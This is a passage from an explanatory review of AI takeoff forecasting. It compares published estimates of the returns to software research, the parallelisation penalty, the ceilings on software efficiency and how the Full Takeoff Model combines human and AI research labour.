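| One third | 0.83 | 0.63 |
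| One half | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Two thirds | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The right share is hard to estimate from historical data because both inputs rose together, which also makes it hard to separate β from λ. Forecasters have to use another source, such as research budgets. Tadepalli reports a calculation based on Ho and Whitfill's figures, in which compute makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 130%. Staff numbers grow at 85%. Combined input therefore grows at about 115%, and software progress of 92% a year gives an r of 0.80 for doubling both inputs. Doubling staff alone would give a third of that, about 0.27.

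*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also concludes that this problem biases existing estimates upward. It adds that rising compute may have made some software gains possible. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

The bias matters most when AI systems add much research labour while compute hardly grows, as is also the case with gains that depend on the scale of training. Forecasting that situation requires the value of r for researchers alone.

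### How Forethought corrected the estimates

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published two papers that use r to forecast progress after AI systems have taken over AI research. In the earlier one, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that r is between 1 and 4 by dividing the pace of software progress in several domains by the growth in research input.

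Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, settled on a median of 1.2. They began with Epoch's estimate for computer vision and corrected it in five steps:

| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Developers also improve AI models after the main training phase | 4 |
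| Cut by a quarter | Experiment compute would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The doubling in the first correction changes what r measures. If training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can use the same chips to train a better AI model. Davidson and Houlden ask how many extra copies of the old model would help research as much as that improvement. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the gain is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They chose 2, giving more weight to the experiments.

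The next increase covers fine-tuning, better prompting and software that helps an AI model carry out long tasks. These methods can improve results a lot, but the gains may shrink quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a judgement that no measurement supports.

The reduction for experiment compute is also a judgement, and it is mild compared with the previous table. Elsewhere, the paper gives researchers and compute equal shares of research input. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed would halve r. The paper cuts r by only a quarter, on the view that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so laboratories can't do many more such experiments than before. If that is wrong and r should be halved, the remaining corrections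 bring the median to about 0.8.

The factor of 9/16 corrects for the easy gains that researchers could make each time a larger scale of hardware became available. It replaces Epoch's nine-month doubling time with the 16 months that OpenAI measured at a fixed level of performance. Progress might be slightly faster than OpenAI's figure if the scale of hardware were held constant, because the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time.

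For the final correction, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become about ten orders of magnitude more efficient and that r falls evenly to zero as it does. Each order of magnitude then lowers r by 0.17. They expect about three orders of magnitude by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5.

The newer estimate of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of the median. The median is close to Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25, but this only weakly confirms his figure because the newer one includes gains in capability. Without the two upward corrections, reducing r by the same proportions as before would give about 0.4, the bottom of the range.

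### A 2026 estimate based on the cost of running AI

Tadepalli estimates capability separately from r. His r counts only how much more research work AI systems can do with the same computation, on tasks they can already perform. The relevant measure is inference efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to run a trained AI model at a given level of performance. Most earlier estimates instead used the computation needed for training.

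He took a weighted average of four growth rates and got 92% a year. He gave half the weight to the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for models that anyone can download, a rate of 117%. He divided the other half equally among three measures of training efficiency: 99% for language models, 92% for image recognition and 9% for language-model improvements that don't depend on scale.

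Staff at leading AI laboratories grew about 86% a year after late 2022. Dividing 92% by 86% gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The result depends heavily on both choices. The 9% rate by itself would give an r of 0.1. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise r to about 4. The sector-wide figure may be a better measure of total research if the leading laboratories grew mainly by hiring from other companies, but the figure for those laboratories alone may be better if they produced most of the progress. The data also cover different periods, with the staff data starting in late 2022, the inference data running from April 2024 to November 2025, and the training data going back to 2012.

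### Comparing the estimates with 1.25

| Source | Field and period | What r measures | r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Image recognition, about 2012–2020 | Training efficiency against salary-weighted authors, halved for AGI | 1.25 | 0.8–5, sampled |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engine, 2013–2024 | Running efficiency against tests per day, λ/β | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
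| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training efficiency against authors, λ/β | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Practice needed against authors, λ/β | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Solver efficiency against authors, λ/β | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Solver efficiency against authors, λ/β | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
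| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Returns to software research | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Returns to software research | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | Pace of progress divided by input growth | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI research after full automation, adjusted to 2030 | Efficiency and capability with compute fixed, λα/β | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6, assumed |
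| Tadepalli | Mostly language models, 2012–2025 | Mainly inference efficiency against laboratory staff, penalty included | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Most of the central values are between 0.8 and 1.9, and 1.25 is inside every interval except those for the chess engine and SAT solvers. But the rows are not independent. Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from Epoch's figure for computer vision, and Tadepalli's average also includes Epoch's work on vision and language models. Of the estimates based on authors or staff, only Davidson and Houlden's corrects for the contribution of experiment compute, and only roughly.

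These estimates also need converting before they go into the Full Takeoff Model, because it has separate settings for r and the parallelisation penalty, while the later papers fold the penalty into r. If a simulation raises each year's research input to the power λ before adding it to the total, the matching value of r is 1/β, which is the published λ/β divided by λ. For Stockfish, dividing 0.83 by the fitted λ of 0.39 gives 2.1. With the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, Tadepalli's 1.07 becomes 1.8, and a setting of 1.25 in such a simulation is equivalent to only 0.75 in the later papers.

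Converting Davidson and Houlden's own 1.2 also requires dividing by the researchers' share of 0.5, which gives 4. That figure still shouldn't go into the takeoff model, because it includes capability gains that the model already calculates from the size of the largest training run.

Davidson derived his original r of 1.25 from a ratio of growth rates, which in a steady state already includes the effect of any parallelisation penalty. A simulation that uses 1.25 and then applies λ to each year's input counts the penalty twice. With a λ of 0.6, r would have to be about 2.1 to reproduce the growth rates he started from.

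## Turning research effort into progress: accumulation, parallel work and the ceiling

An estimate of r describes how past research related to past progress. To use it in a forecast, the Full Takeoff Model needs a rule that turns each year's research into a new level of software efficiency. The rule treats research as a stock that builds up over time, with a penalty for doing a lot of research at once and a ceiling on how efficient software can become.

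### The update rule

Leaving the ceiling aside, the calculation for one year has four steps:

1. Measure the year's research input, I, which combines the work of people and AI systems.
2. Raise I to the power λ, the parallelisation penalty.
3. Add the result to R, the running total from all earlier years.
4. Work out the factor by which R has grown and raise it to the power r. Software efficiency grows by the resulting factor.

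If a year's work enlarges R by 10% and r is 1.25, for example, software becomes 1.1^1.25 = 1.127 times as efficient.

Economists usually write the same relation in terms of what each year's research adds:

**software efficiency added per year = constant × I^λ × A^φ**

A is the current software efficiency, and φ measures how much existing software helps or hinders further research. This is the Jones equation with both sides multiplied by A, so φ = 1 − β. Because A is proportional to R^r, each unit added to R raises A by an amount proportional to R^(r−1), and therefore to A^(1−1/r). So φ = 1 − 1/r, or r = 1/(1−φ).

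An r of 1.25 corresponds to a φ of 0.2. If software becomes a hundred times as efficient, each researcher adds 100^0.2 ≈ 2.5 times as much efficiency as before. But a given percentage gain requires adding a hundred times as much, so it takes about 40 times the work. With an r of 0.8, φ is −0.25, and each researcher adds less in absolute terms as software improves.

Each doubling of software efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. The multiple is 2.4 when r is 0.8, 1.7 when r is 1.25 and 1.3 when r is 2.5. A thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, requires the running total of research effort to grow about 5,800-fold when r is 0.8, 256-fold when r is 1.25 and 16-fold when r is 2.5.

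In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that 20,000 good researchers work on AI software and that efficiency doubles about every two years, so a doubling takes about 40,000 researcher-years. If research grows at 23% a year for the 20 years before AGI, the running total rises a hundredfold and a doubling then takes about 4 million researcher-years.

### The delay before faster investment has its full effect

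Davidson forecasts 31% software growth after wake-up by multiplying r by the growth rate of annual research. But r applies to the growth rate of the running total of research, which takes years to catch up with a change in annual research growth.

Suppose annual input has long grown at 20% and there is no penalty, so λ is 1. The total is then five times the current year's input, and current work enlarges it at a rate of 20% a year. If input growth now rises to 25%, the total initially keeps growing at 20%, because the amount of research under way has not yet changed. After t years its growth rate is 1/(4 + e^(−0.25t)):

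| Years after the change | Growth of annual input | Growth of the running total | Growth of software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21.7% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 25% | 23.3% | 29.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 24.5% | 30.6% |

After five years, software is 3.9 times as efficient as at the start. It would have been 4.8 times as efficient with an immediate move to 31%, and 3.5 times as efficient with no change in investment. So in its first five years, the extra investment produces only about a third of the gain that the simple multiplication suggests.

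A simulation that keeps a running total includes this delay automatically, so the error arises only in calculations by hand. Davidson accounts for the delay by hand in his hardware forecast. Growth in annual spending on chip research has slowed from about 10% to about 4%, and he estimates that cumulative spending is now growing at about 6%.

A sudden jump in the amount of research, as opposed to its growth rate, immediately speeds up software progress. If AI systems made annual input ten times larger overnight, the growth rate of the running total would rise from 20% to 200%, and that of software efficiency from 25% to 250%. If input then stayed at the new level, the total would triple within a year and software growth would fall to 83%. Software growth in the model can therefore respond quickly to a large supply of AI labour, even though it responds slowly to investment.

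### The penalty for working in parallel

The parallelisation penalty represents the output lost when researchers work at the same time. Two teams may make the same discovery, large groups spend time coordinating, and some experiments can't start until others finish. With a λ of 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises a year's contribution by 62%, and a tenfold increase raises it fivefold.

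These losses are separate from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which r measures. With a λ of 0.7, a hundred researchers working for two years add 23% more to the running total than two hundred working for one year, although both groups put in the same number of researcher-years.

The best-guess setting in the model's online playground is 0.7, according to Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. Davidson and Houlden later used 0.6 and said they knew of no good evidence about the value.

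Records of past research can't separate λ from r if research input has grown steadily. When annual input I grows at 20%, I^λ grows at λ × 20%. The running total eventually grows at the same rate, so software efficiency grows at r × λ × 20%. Davidson's halved estimate of past progress is 25%, so r × λ must be 1.25. A λ of 1 with an r of 1.25, a λ of 0.7 with an r of 1.79, and a λ of 0.1 with an r of 12.5 all fit this history equally well.

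Davidson and Houlden deal with this by choosing the combined returns and the penalty independently in each simulation, then calculating β from the two. They considered the objection that β is more fundamental and should be chosen directly, but replied that the data measure the ratio of output growth to input growth. To match that measured ratio, a simulation with a milder penalty must also have improvements get harder to find more quickly.

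Anyone running the Full Takeoff Model has to make the same adjustment, which raises r from 1.25 to 1.79 if λ is 0.7. A user should check which of the two values a given run contains, because they produce very different forecasts:

| | λ = 1, r = 1.25 | λ = 0.7, r = 1.25 | λ = 0.7, r = 1.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software growth with input growing at 20% | 25% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Software growth with input growing at 25% | 31% | 22% | 31% |
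| Doubling time with input growing at 25% | 2.2 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Gain over ten years at that rate | 23-fold | 9-fold | 23-fold |
| Immediate effect of ten times more input on the pace | 10-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Eventual effect of ten times more input on efficiency | 18-fold | 7.5-fold | 18-fold |

The growth rates are the ones the model settles into after the delay. The last row compares software efficiency with what it would have been if annual input had continued on its old path instead of staying ten times higher. Once r has been adjusted, λ affects how long that gain takes to arrive but not its eventual size. The timing matters little while research grows by a quarter each year, but it matters a great deal if AI multiplies research within months.

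### Kannegieter's objection

Kannegieter thinks a λ of 0.7 is much too optimistic. The playground cites Besiroglu's dissertation to support its setting, but Besiroglu's own estimates of λ for machine learning run from 0.02 to 0.13. The dissertation also mentions a value of about 0.2, from Sequeira and Neves's statistical review of other studies, but only as a contrast with its own results. At the top of Besiroglu's range, doubling the amount of research would raise a year's contribution by 9%.

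Kannegieter also expects AI research to be unusually wasteful, because hype attracts investors who can't tell good projects from hopeless ones and rival companies pay for the same work. The United States and China also duplicate each other's work, since their research is partly separate for national security reasons. In the playground, strengthening the penalty moved the best-guess date for full automation from 2040 to 2045.

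The size of the delay depends on the other settings. In the exchange headed *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a commenter changed λ from 0.7 to 0.1 and found a delay of two years with the aggressive settings and three with their own. Kannegieter agreed that the five-year delay applied only to the best-guess settings, and added that the conservative settings gave an even longer one.

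Lowering λ alone makes the model understate the progress that human researchers make. If r stays at 1.25 while λ falls to 0.1, their product falls to 0.125, and research growing at 20% a year would improve software by only 2.5% a year. That is a tenth of the rate Davidson started from and far below every measurement of past progress. Unless the playground adjusts r automatically, part of the five-year delay comes from a slowdown in human research that has not happened. The model also applies the penalty to hardware research, so software accounts for only some of the delay.

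A forecaster who accepts Besiroglu's range and also wants to match past progress needs an r of about 12.5. Each doubling would take only 6% more effort than the last, so software would barely get harder to improve. The forecast for human research would be much the same as before, but a sudden tenfold increase in researchers would raise the pace of progress by only 26%.

Davidson conceded that his penalty might be too mild, but gave three reasons to be cautious about making it harsher. Salaries rise when a field attracts more money, so part of the extra spending buys no extra research. This makes the penalty look severe in spending data, but Davidson based his investment figures on how quickly the number of people could grow. The average quality of researchers also tends to fall as a field expands, which wouldn't happen with copies of an AI system. Finally, a laboratory with AGI could run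 fewer copies at much higher speed, which would be especially valuable if the penalty on parallel work were severe.

One commenter asked why the penalty should apply if AI does half of each researcher's work, since the same number of people would then work twice as fast. Another suggested that AI systems able to instantly share what they learn would behave more like one very large researcher than like a crowd. A third argued that secrecy, rival firms and ill-informed investors are common in other industries too. Kannegieter accepted that the argument needed a comparison with other fields but maintained that hype makes AI worse in this respect, and the third commenter agreed about the hype.

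### Faster researchers and very large numbers of them

Davidson and Houlden compare the effects of having more researchers and having faster ones, using the example of an AI system that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The penalty for parallel work applies to the number of copies but not to their speed. In their calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, and making each one 30 times faster speeds it up 5.5-fold. Together, the two changes speed it up 15-fold. These figures are fairly low because they also account for a fixed supply of experiment compute.

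Under the same formula, 900 copies at human speed would make progress only 7.7 times as fast, while one copy at 900 times human speed would make it 30 times as fast. The Full Takeoff Model raises total research input to the power λ, so it gives the same speedup in both cases. If AI researchers turn out to be much faster than people, the model underestimates their effect for any given λ.

The model may also overestimate the effect of AI labour. With a constant λ, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. If λ is 0.7, a millionfold increase in research input would speed up progress about 16,000-fold. Software that had been doubling every two years would start doubling in a little over an hour, which is less time than most training experiments take.

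Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this extrapolation is implausible. He compares AI research to a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them do more of this work in parallel.

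Trammell therefore adds a variable that he calls parallelisation technology. Either the amount of research available or the technology for dividing and combining the work limits useful research input, whichever is scarcer. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example of this technology. He thinks the technology has usually improved fast enough for the supply of researchers to be the main constraint. If he is right, a forecaster could learn little from historical data about the limit that AI labour might run into.

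More computing power doesn't remove the limit. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to build and compare. So researchers have to learn from one experiment before choosing the next, and some steps in each training run must also happen in order.

AI researchers might still be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. He expects a large one-off improvement when AI takes over research, after which the limit would rise only as fast as coordination technology improves.

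Nobody knows how fast that would be, because researchers have barely studied the question. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Because the time is fixed, the experiment could separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, which isn't possible with historical data.

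### The ceiling

Software efficiency must have some limit, since no algorithm will let a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. A constant r would let software keep improving forever as long as research continues, so the Full Takeoff Model sets a maximum for software efficiency and lowers r towards zero as efficiency approaches it.

The *Takeoff speeds report* explains that, for hardware, a constant r already makes each doubling harder than the last, and a falling r makes the difficulty rise faster. Davidson calls the falling r a conservative adjustment to the historical trend. He did not study the physical limits of current chips, and he notes that progress could even speed up under a new approach to computing.

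For software, Davidson and Houlden lower r by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling:

**r after n doublings = starting r × (1 − n ÷ total doublings to the ceiling)**

Suppose human research grows steadily at 25% a year and r starts at 1.25. The table applies the formula to two round-number ceilings. These are not the Full Takeoff Model's own settings, and anyone reproducing its results will need the settings and exact formula from the playground.

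| Improvement in software efficiency | No ceiling | Ceiling ten orders of magnitude away | Ceiling five orders of magnitude away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.4 years | 7.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 100-fold | 14.7 years | 16.4 years | 18.8 years |
| 10,000-fold | 29.5 years | 37.6 years | 59.3 years |

A ceiling delays the first tenfold gain by less than a year, even if it is only five orders of magnitude away. Its effect over the whole period before AGI is larger but still modest. If the running total of research grows a hundredfold before AGI, as in Davidson's rough example, software becomes 316 times as efficient with no ceiling, 163 times with the more distant ceiling and 93 times with the nearer one. The largest difference is about half an order of magnitude. By comparison, training runs in July 2022 were about eleven and a half orders of magnitude short of the model's best-guess requirement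 for AGI.

The ceiling matters when many orders of magnitude of improvement have to come from software alone. Human researchers would take decades to achieve that, but AI researchers might do it within a year or two of AGI.

### Estimates of how far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume the first AI system able to take over AI research will need 10²⁸ FLOP of training, which makes human learning four orders of magnitude more efficient. They use a range of two to six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty in both numbers.

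Human learning is also far from perfect. They list seven ways in which a machine might improve on it:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3- to 10-fold |
| Using better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
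| Combining the best features of different human brains | 3- to 10-fold |
| Using a better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3- to 30-fold |
| Coordinating directly instead of through language | 3- to 10-fold |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI training and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. They treat every value in that range as equally likely in their simulations.

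Most of the figures in the table are guesses, and the first has the widest range. It is based on applying the Chinchilla rule for language models, about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, to the brain. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of information in thirty years, at one a second, so by that rule it receives far too little data. But the brain may follow a completely different rule. Davidson and Houlden also acknowledge that their total is much larger than any gain so far. The largest they cite is a hundredfold reduction over three years in the computation needed to match GPT-2.

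Their range also can't be used directly as a ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model. The range measures progress from the point when AI takes over AI research, while the takeoff model counts from 2020, so a user would have to add the progress made in between. The range also describes how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training computation. The takeoff model treats this gain as equivalent to reducing the computation needed for a fixed level of capability, but the limit on that reduction may be much closer. For instance, nobody could train AGI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce a single word.

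### One path with and without a ceiling

The formula for a period when AI systems do all the research and the supply of chips is fixed is:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

Here p measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra AI labour. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.3, multiplying a λ of 0.6 by the researchers' share of one half. Their r, which already includes the penalty and gains in capability, starts at 1.2. They assume that software, measured in the same way, currently doubles every three months. Full automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 11 days.

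Without a ceiling, each doubling takes 3.4% less time than the one before. The times shrink so quickly that the formula produces infinite efficiency after 11 months. With a ceiling, progress starts to slow down once r falls below 1. The midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range is 11 years of progress at the recent pace, which they convert into 44 doublings, and the low end is six years, or 24 doublings. r falls below 1 after eight doublings with the more distant ceiling and after five with the nearer one. Running their formula with these values gives:

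| Months after full automation | Doublings with no ceiling | Ceiling after 44 doublings | Ceiling after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 49.1 | 22.8 | 17.6 |
| 12 | no finite value | 26.0 | 19.0 |

The ceiling makes almost no difference for the first three months. After a year it determines the result, although raising it from 24 to 44 doublings adds only seven doublings to that result.

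How r falls matters at least as much as where the ceiling is. If r stayed at 1.2 until software reached the limit, instead of falling a little with each doubling, all 44 doublings would take less than nine months. Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption of an even decline is very specific and could be either too cautious or too aggressive.

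## Dividing the research between people and AI systems

The model represents the research that people and AI systems do in a year as a single figure, I, which the update rule converts into progress. If people do all the research, I is the number of researchers, L. If AI systems do all of it, I is proportional to C, the effective compute that runs them. During most of takeoff, people and AI systems each do some of the research, so the forecast depends on how the model combines L and C.

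### The simple mixed form

Davidson divides software research into a large number of cognitive tasks, of which AI performs a fraction f. He weights the tasks by value, as in the wider economy. Economists have used task-based models of automation for some time, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* names one by Aghion, Jones and Jones as a forerunner. In the simplest version, total research input is the product of the inputs to all the tasks, so neglecting any one of them would bring research to a halt. People divide their time evenly among the tasks they still do, and AI systems do the same with theirs. The result is:

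**I = L^(1−f) × C^f**

The short formula equals L when f is 0 and C when f is 1. The Full Takeoff Model starts with f slightly above zero because researchers already use calculators and spreadsheets for some of their thinking. The short formula omits a factor that equals 1 when f is 0 or 1 and rises to 2 when AI does half the tasks, so comparisons of research levels at different values of f need to include it.

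For a fixed f, the growth rates combine as a weighted average:

**growth rate of I = (1−f) × growth rate of L + f × growth rate of C**

Suppose AI performs a quarter of research tasks, human effort grows at 25% a year and effective compute grows at 100%. Research input then grows at about 44% a year, with people contributing 19 percentage points (0.75 × 25%) and AI contributing 25 (0.25 × 100%). With an r of 1.25 and no parallelisation penalty, software efficiency would eventually grow at 55% a year and double every 15 months, compared with 31% and 27 months if people did all the research.

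The 25% is growth in research spending. Davidson assumes that real salaries rise by 2% a year, so the number of researchers grows by 23%. Using 23% instead of 25% lowers the growth of research input from 44% to 42%.

Davidson uses the same formula to estimate when AI starts to contribute more to the growth of research than rising human effort does. AI contributes f × 100% and people contribute (1 − f) × 25%, so AI overtakes people when f reaches 0.2. Bottlenecks in the tasks that people still do delay the crossover. Allowing for both people's shrinking share of the tasks and these bottlenecks, Davidson guesses that it happens at an f of about 0.35.

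The crossover also depends on how fast effective compute grows, and 100% is only a rough estimate. With 50% growth, AI would overtake people at an f of 0.33, and with 200% growth, at 0.11.

### When AI takes over a task

AI takes over a task once the largest training run is big enough for AI to perform it and there is enough effective compute to replace everyone who does it. The second condition depends on the number of people involved, the compute available for AI researchers, the compute that AI needs to match one person, and any advantages AI has over people, such as working without sleep.

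A rough calculation shows why the second condition rarely matters. The model assumes 1.6 million software researchers, so the first fifth of the tasks takes the work of 320,000 people. Davidson's central estimate is that AI at the 20% mark needs 10¹⁵ 2020-FLOP per second to replace one person, so replacing all 320,000 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ 2020-FLOP per second. If the training run that reached the 20% mark used 10³² 2020-FLOP over four months, its chips supply about 10²⁵ 2020-FLOP per second. A tenth of those chips could do the work of the 320,000 people about 3,000 times over.

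Running AGI takes about 10¹⁷ 2020-FLOP per second for each person, a hundred times the requirement at the 20% mark, while the training requirement rises ten-thousandfold. Davidson gives two reasons for the difference. A model that takes ten times as much computation to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train, and training on longer tasks takes more computation without increasing the amount needed to run the finished model.

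The first condition requires a training requirement for every value of f, but there is evidence for at most two, those for 20% and 100% of tasks. The code fills in the rest with a fixed formula. It divides the effective FLOP gap, measured in orders of magnitude, into seven equal steps. The 50% mark is four steps below AGI, the 20% mark is seven steps below, and the first tasks are ten and a half steps below. For the wider economy, the formula gives the following requirements in the best-guess setting and in a variant where AGI is harder to achieve.

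| Share of tasks AI can perform | AGI at 10³⁶, gap of four orders of magnitude | AGI at 10³⁹, gap of seven orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| First tasks | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The two columns match at the 20% mark, but in the right-hand one every easier task takes less compute to automate. A critic who read through the code objected to this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Someone might conclude that the hardest tasks need compute-intensive training by trial and error without changing their view of the easy tasks. The model would then move wake-up about two and a half years earlier, although nothing this person believes supports that change. The critic rewrote the code so that requirements below the 20% mark stay fixed when AGI gets harder.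 In the right-hand case, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

Davidson defends the method by arguing that if tasks lie close together above the 20% mark, they probably do below it too. This is a reasonable default, but it links two quantities that a user may have separate evidence about. He calls the method "pretty hacky", and it doesn't match his own best guess. The formula makes the distance from roughly the first tasks to the 20% mark half as large as the distance from the 20% mark to AGI, whereas he thinks the two are about equal or the lower one is larger. He kept the shorter distance because a longer one would often imply that existing AI could already do well over 1% of all cognitive work, which was inconsistent with the industry's revenue at the time.

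The lower part of the table determines when AI starts to help with software research, so a user who changes the AGI requirement should also check what the model now implies about the first 10% of tasks.

### The two feedback loops

Better software raises f by making the largest training run more effective, and raises C by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. Both changes lead to more research, which improves software further.

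The two loops can run at different speeds. A new algorithm may reduce the compute needed to train AI without reducing the compute needed to run it. It then helps automate new tasks but adds no AI labour to tasks already automated. Davidson mostly uses one software number for both kinds of efficiency, so a forecaster who enters a measured growth rate for training efficiency also assumes that running AI becomes more efficient at the same rate.

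As f rises, the faster-growing input gets more weight, so the growth of research speeds up. Growth may not speed up if the world stops raising the share of its computing power that it gives to AI systems doing research, because C then grows more slowly, or if AI takes over new tasks too slowly to make up for the falling importance of the tasks it already does.

In the simulations Davidson reports, software progress accelerates late. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for software efficiency is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years with five years left, 1.2 years with two years left, and about ten weeks with one year left. Automating hardware research and the wider economy also contributes to the acceleration, because both increase the effective compute available. With all AI automation switched off, takeoff in the best-guess case lasts about 12 years instead of five.

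### Bottlenecks in the tasks people still do

The simple mixed form lets unlimited AI labour raise research input without limit, even if AI can do only a tenth of the tasks. In practice, a laboratory with a million AI programmers and nobody able to choose a good research question would get little from the millionth programmer. The Full Takeoff Model therefore uses a fuller version, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

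**I = [(1−f) × h^ρ + f × a^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Here h is the human labour on each task that people still do, and a is the AI labour on each task that AI does, both measured in human equivalents. The substitution parameter ρ sets how far extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. If ρ is 1, work on any task can replace work on any other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into the simple mixed form. If ρ is very negative, the task with the least labour determines the total. Davidson's best guess for ρ in research is −0.5.

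The gain is smallest when AI only just matches the people it replaces. If AI takes over half the tasks, the people who did them move to the other half, which then has twice as much labour per task. AI must provide at least that much labour per task to take over its own half, so research input at least doubles. In general, if AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks, human labour per remaining task rises from L to L/(1−f), so the smallest gain is a factor of 1/(1−f).

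For the largest possible gain, let AI labour become unlimited. Because ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks to zero and the AI term disappears from the formula. What remains is:

**I = [(1−f) × (L/(1−f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L × 1/(1−f)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))**

With a ρ of −0.5, the exponent is 1 + 2 = 3, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1−f)³. The table gives both limits, two cases between them, and the simple mixed form for comparison. It includes the factor that the short formula leaves out.

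| Share of tasks AI performs | AI matches people on each task | AI does 10 times as much per task | AI does 1,000 times as much per task | Unlimited AI labour | Simple mixed form, AI does 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 1.7× | 1.9× | 1.95× | 5× |
| 50% | 2× | 4.6× | 7.5× | 8× | 63× |
| 75% | 4× | 17× | 53× | 64× | 711× |

Davidson expects AI labour to be plentiful because, once AI researchers can speed up progress, laboratories will want to run many of them. The earlier calculation, in which a tenth of the chips could do the first fifth of the tasks thousands of times over, supports this. If AI labour is plentiful, research input stays close to the upper limit throughout takeoff.

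These gains are increases in annual research input, and the parallelisation penalty reduces their effect on the pace of progress. With a λ of 0.7, eight times as much input initially makes progress 4.3 times as fast.

The upper limits depend heavily on ρ. At an f of 0.5, unlimited AI labour multiplies research input by 32 if ρ is −0.25, by 8 if it is −0.5 and by 4 if it is −1. Davidson calls the empirical evidence for his choice of ρ only weakly relevant. He also relies on a thought experiment about uploading the cleverest human minds to computers and running billions of them at a hundred times normal speed. He thinks they could greatly speed up research but could do much less to increase the supply of goods and services, which needs physical infrastructure. This supports a weaker bottleneck in research than in the economy but doesn't establish how weak. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks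 Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues against applying economists' estimates from other fields to AI research, although it is about how far thinking can replace computing power for experiments.

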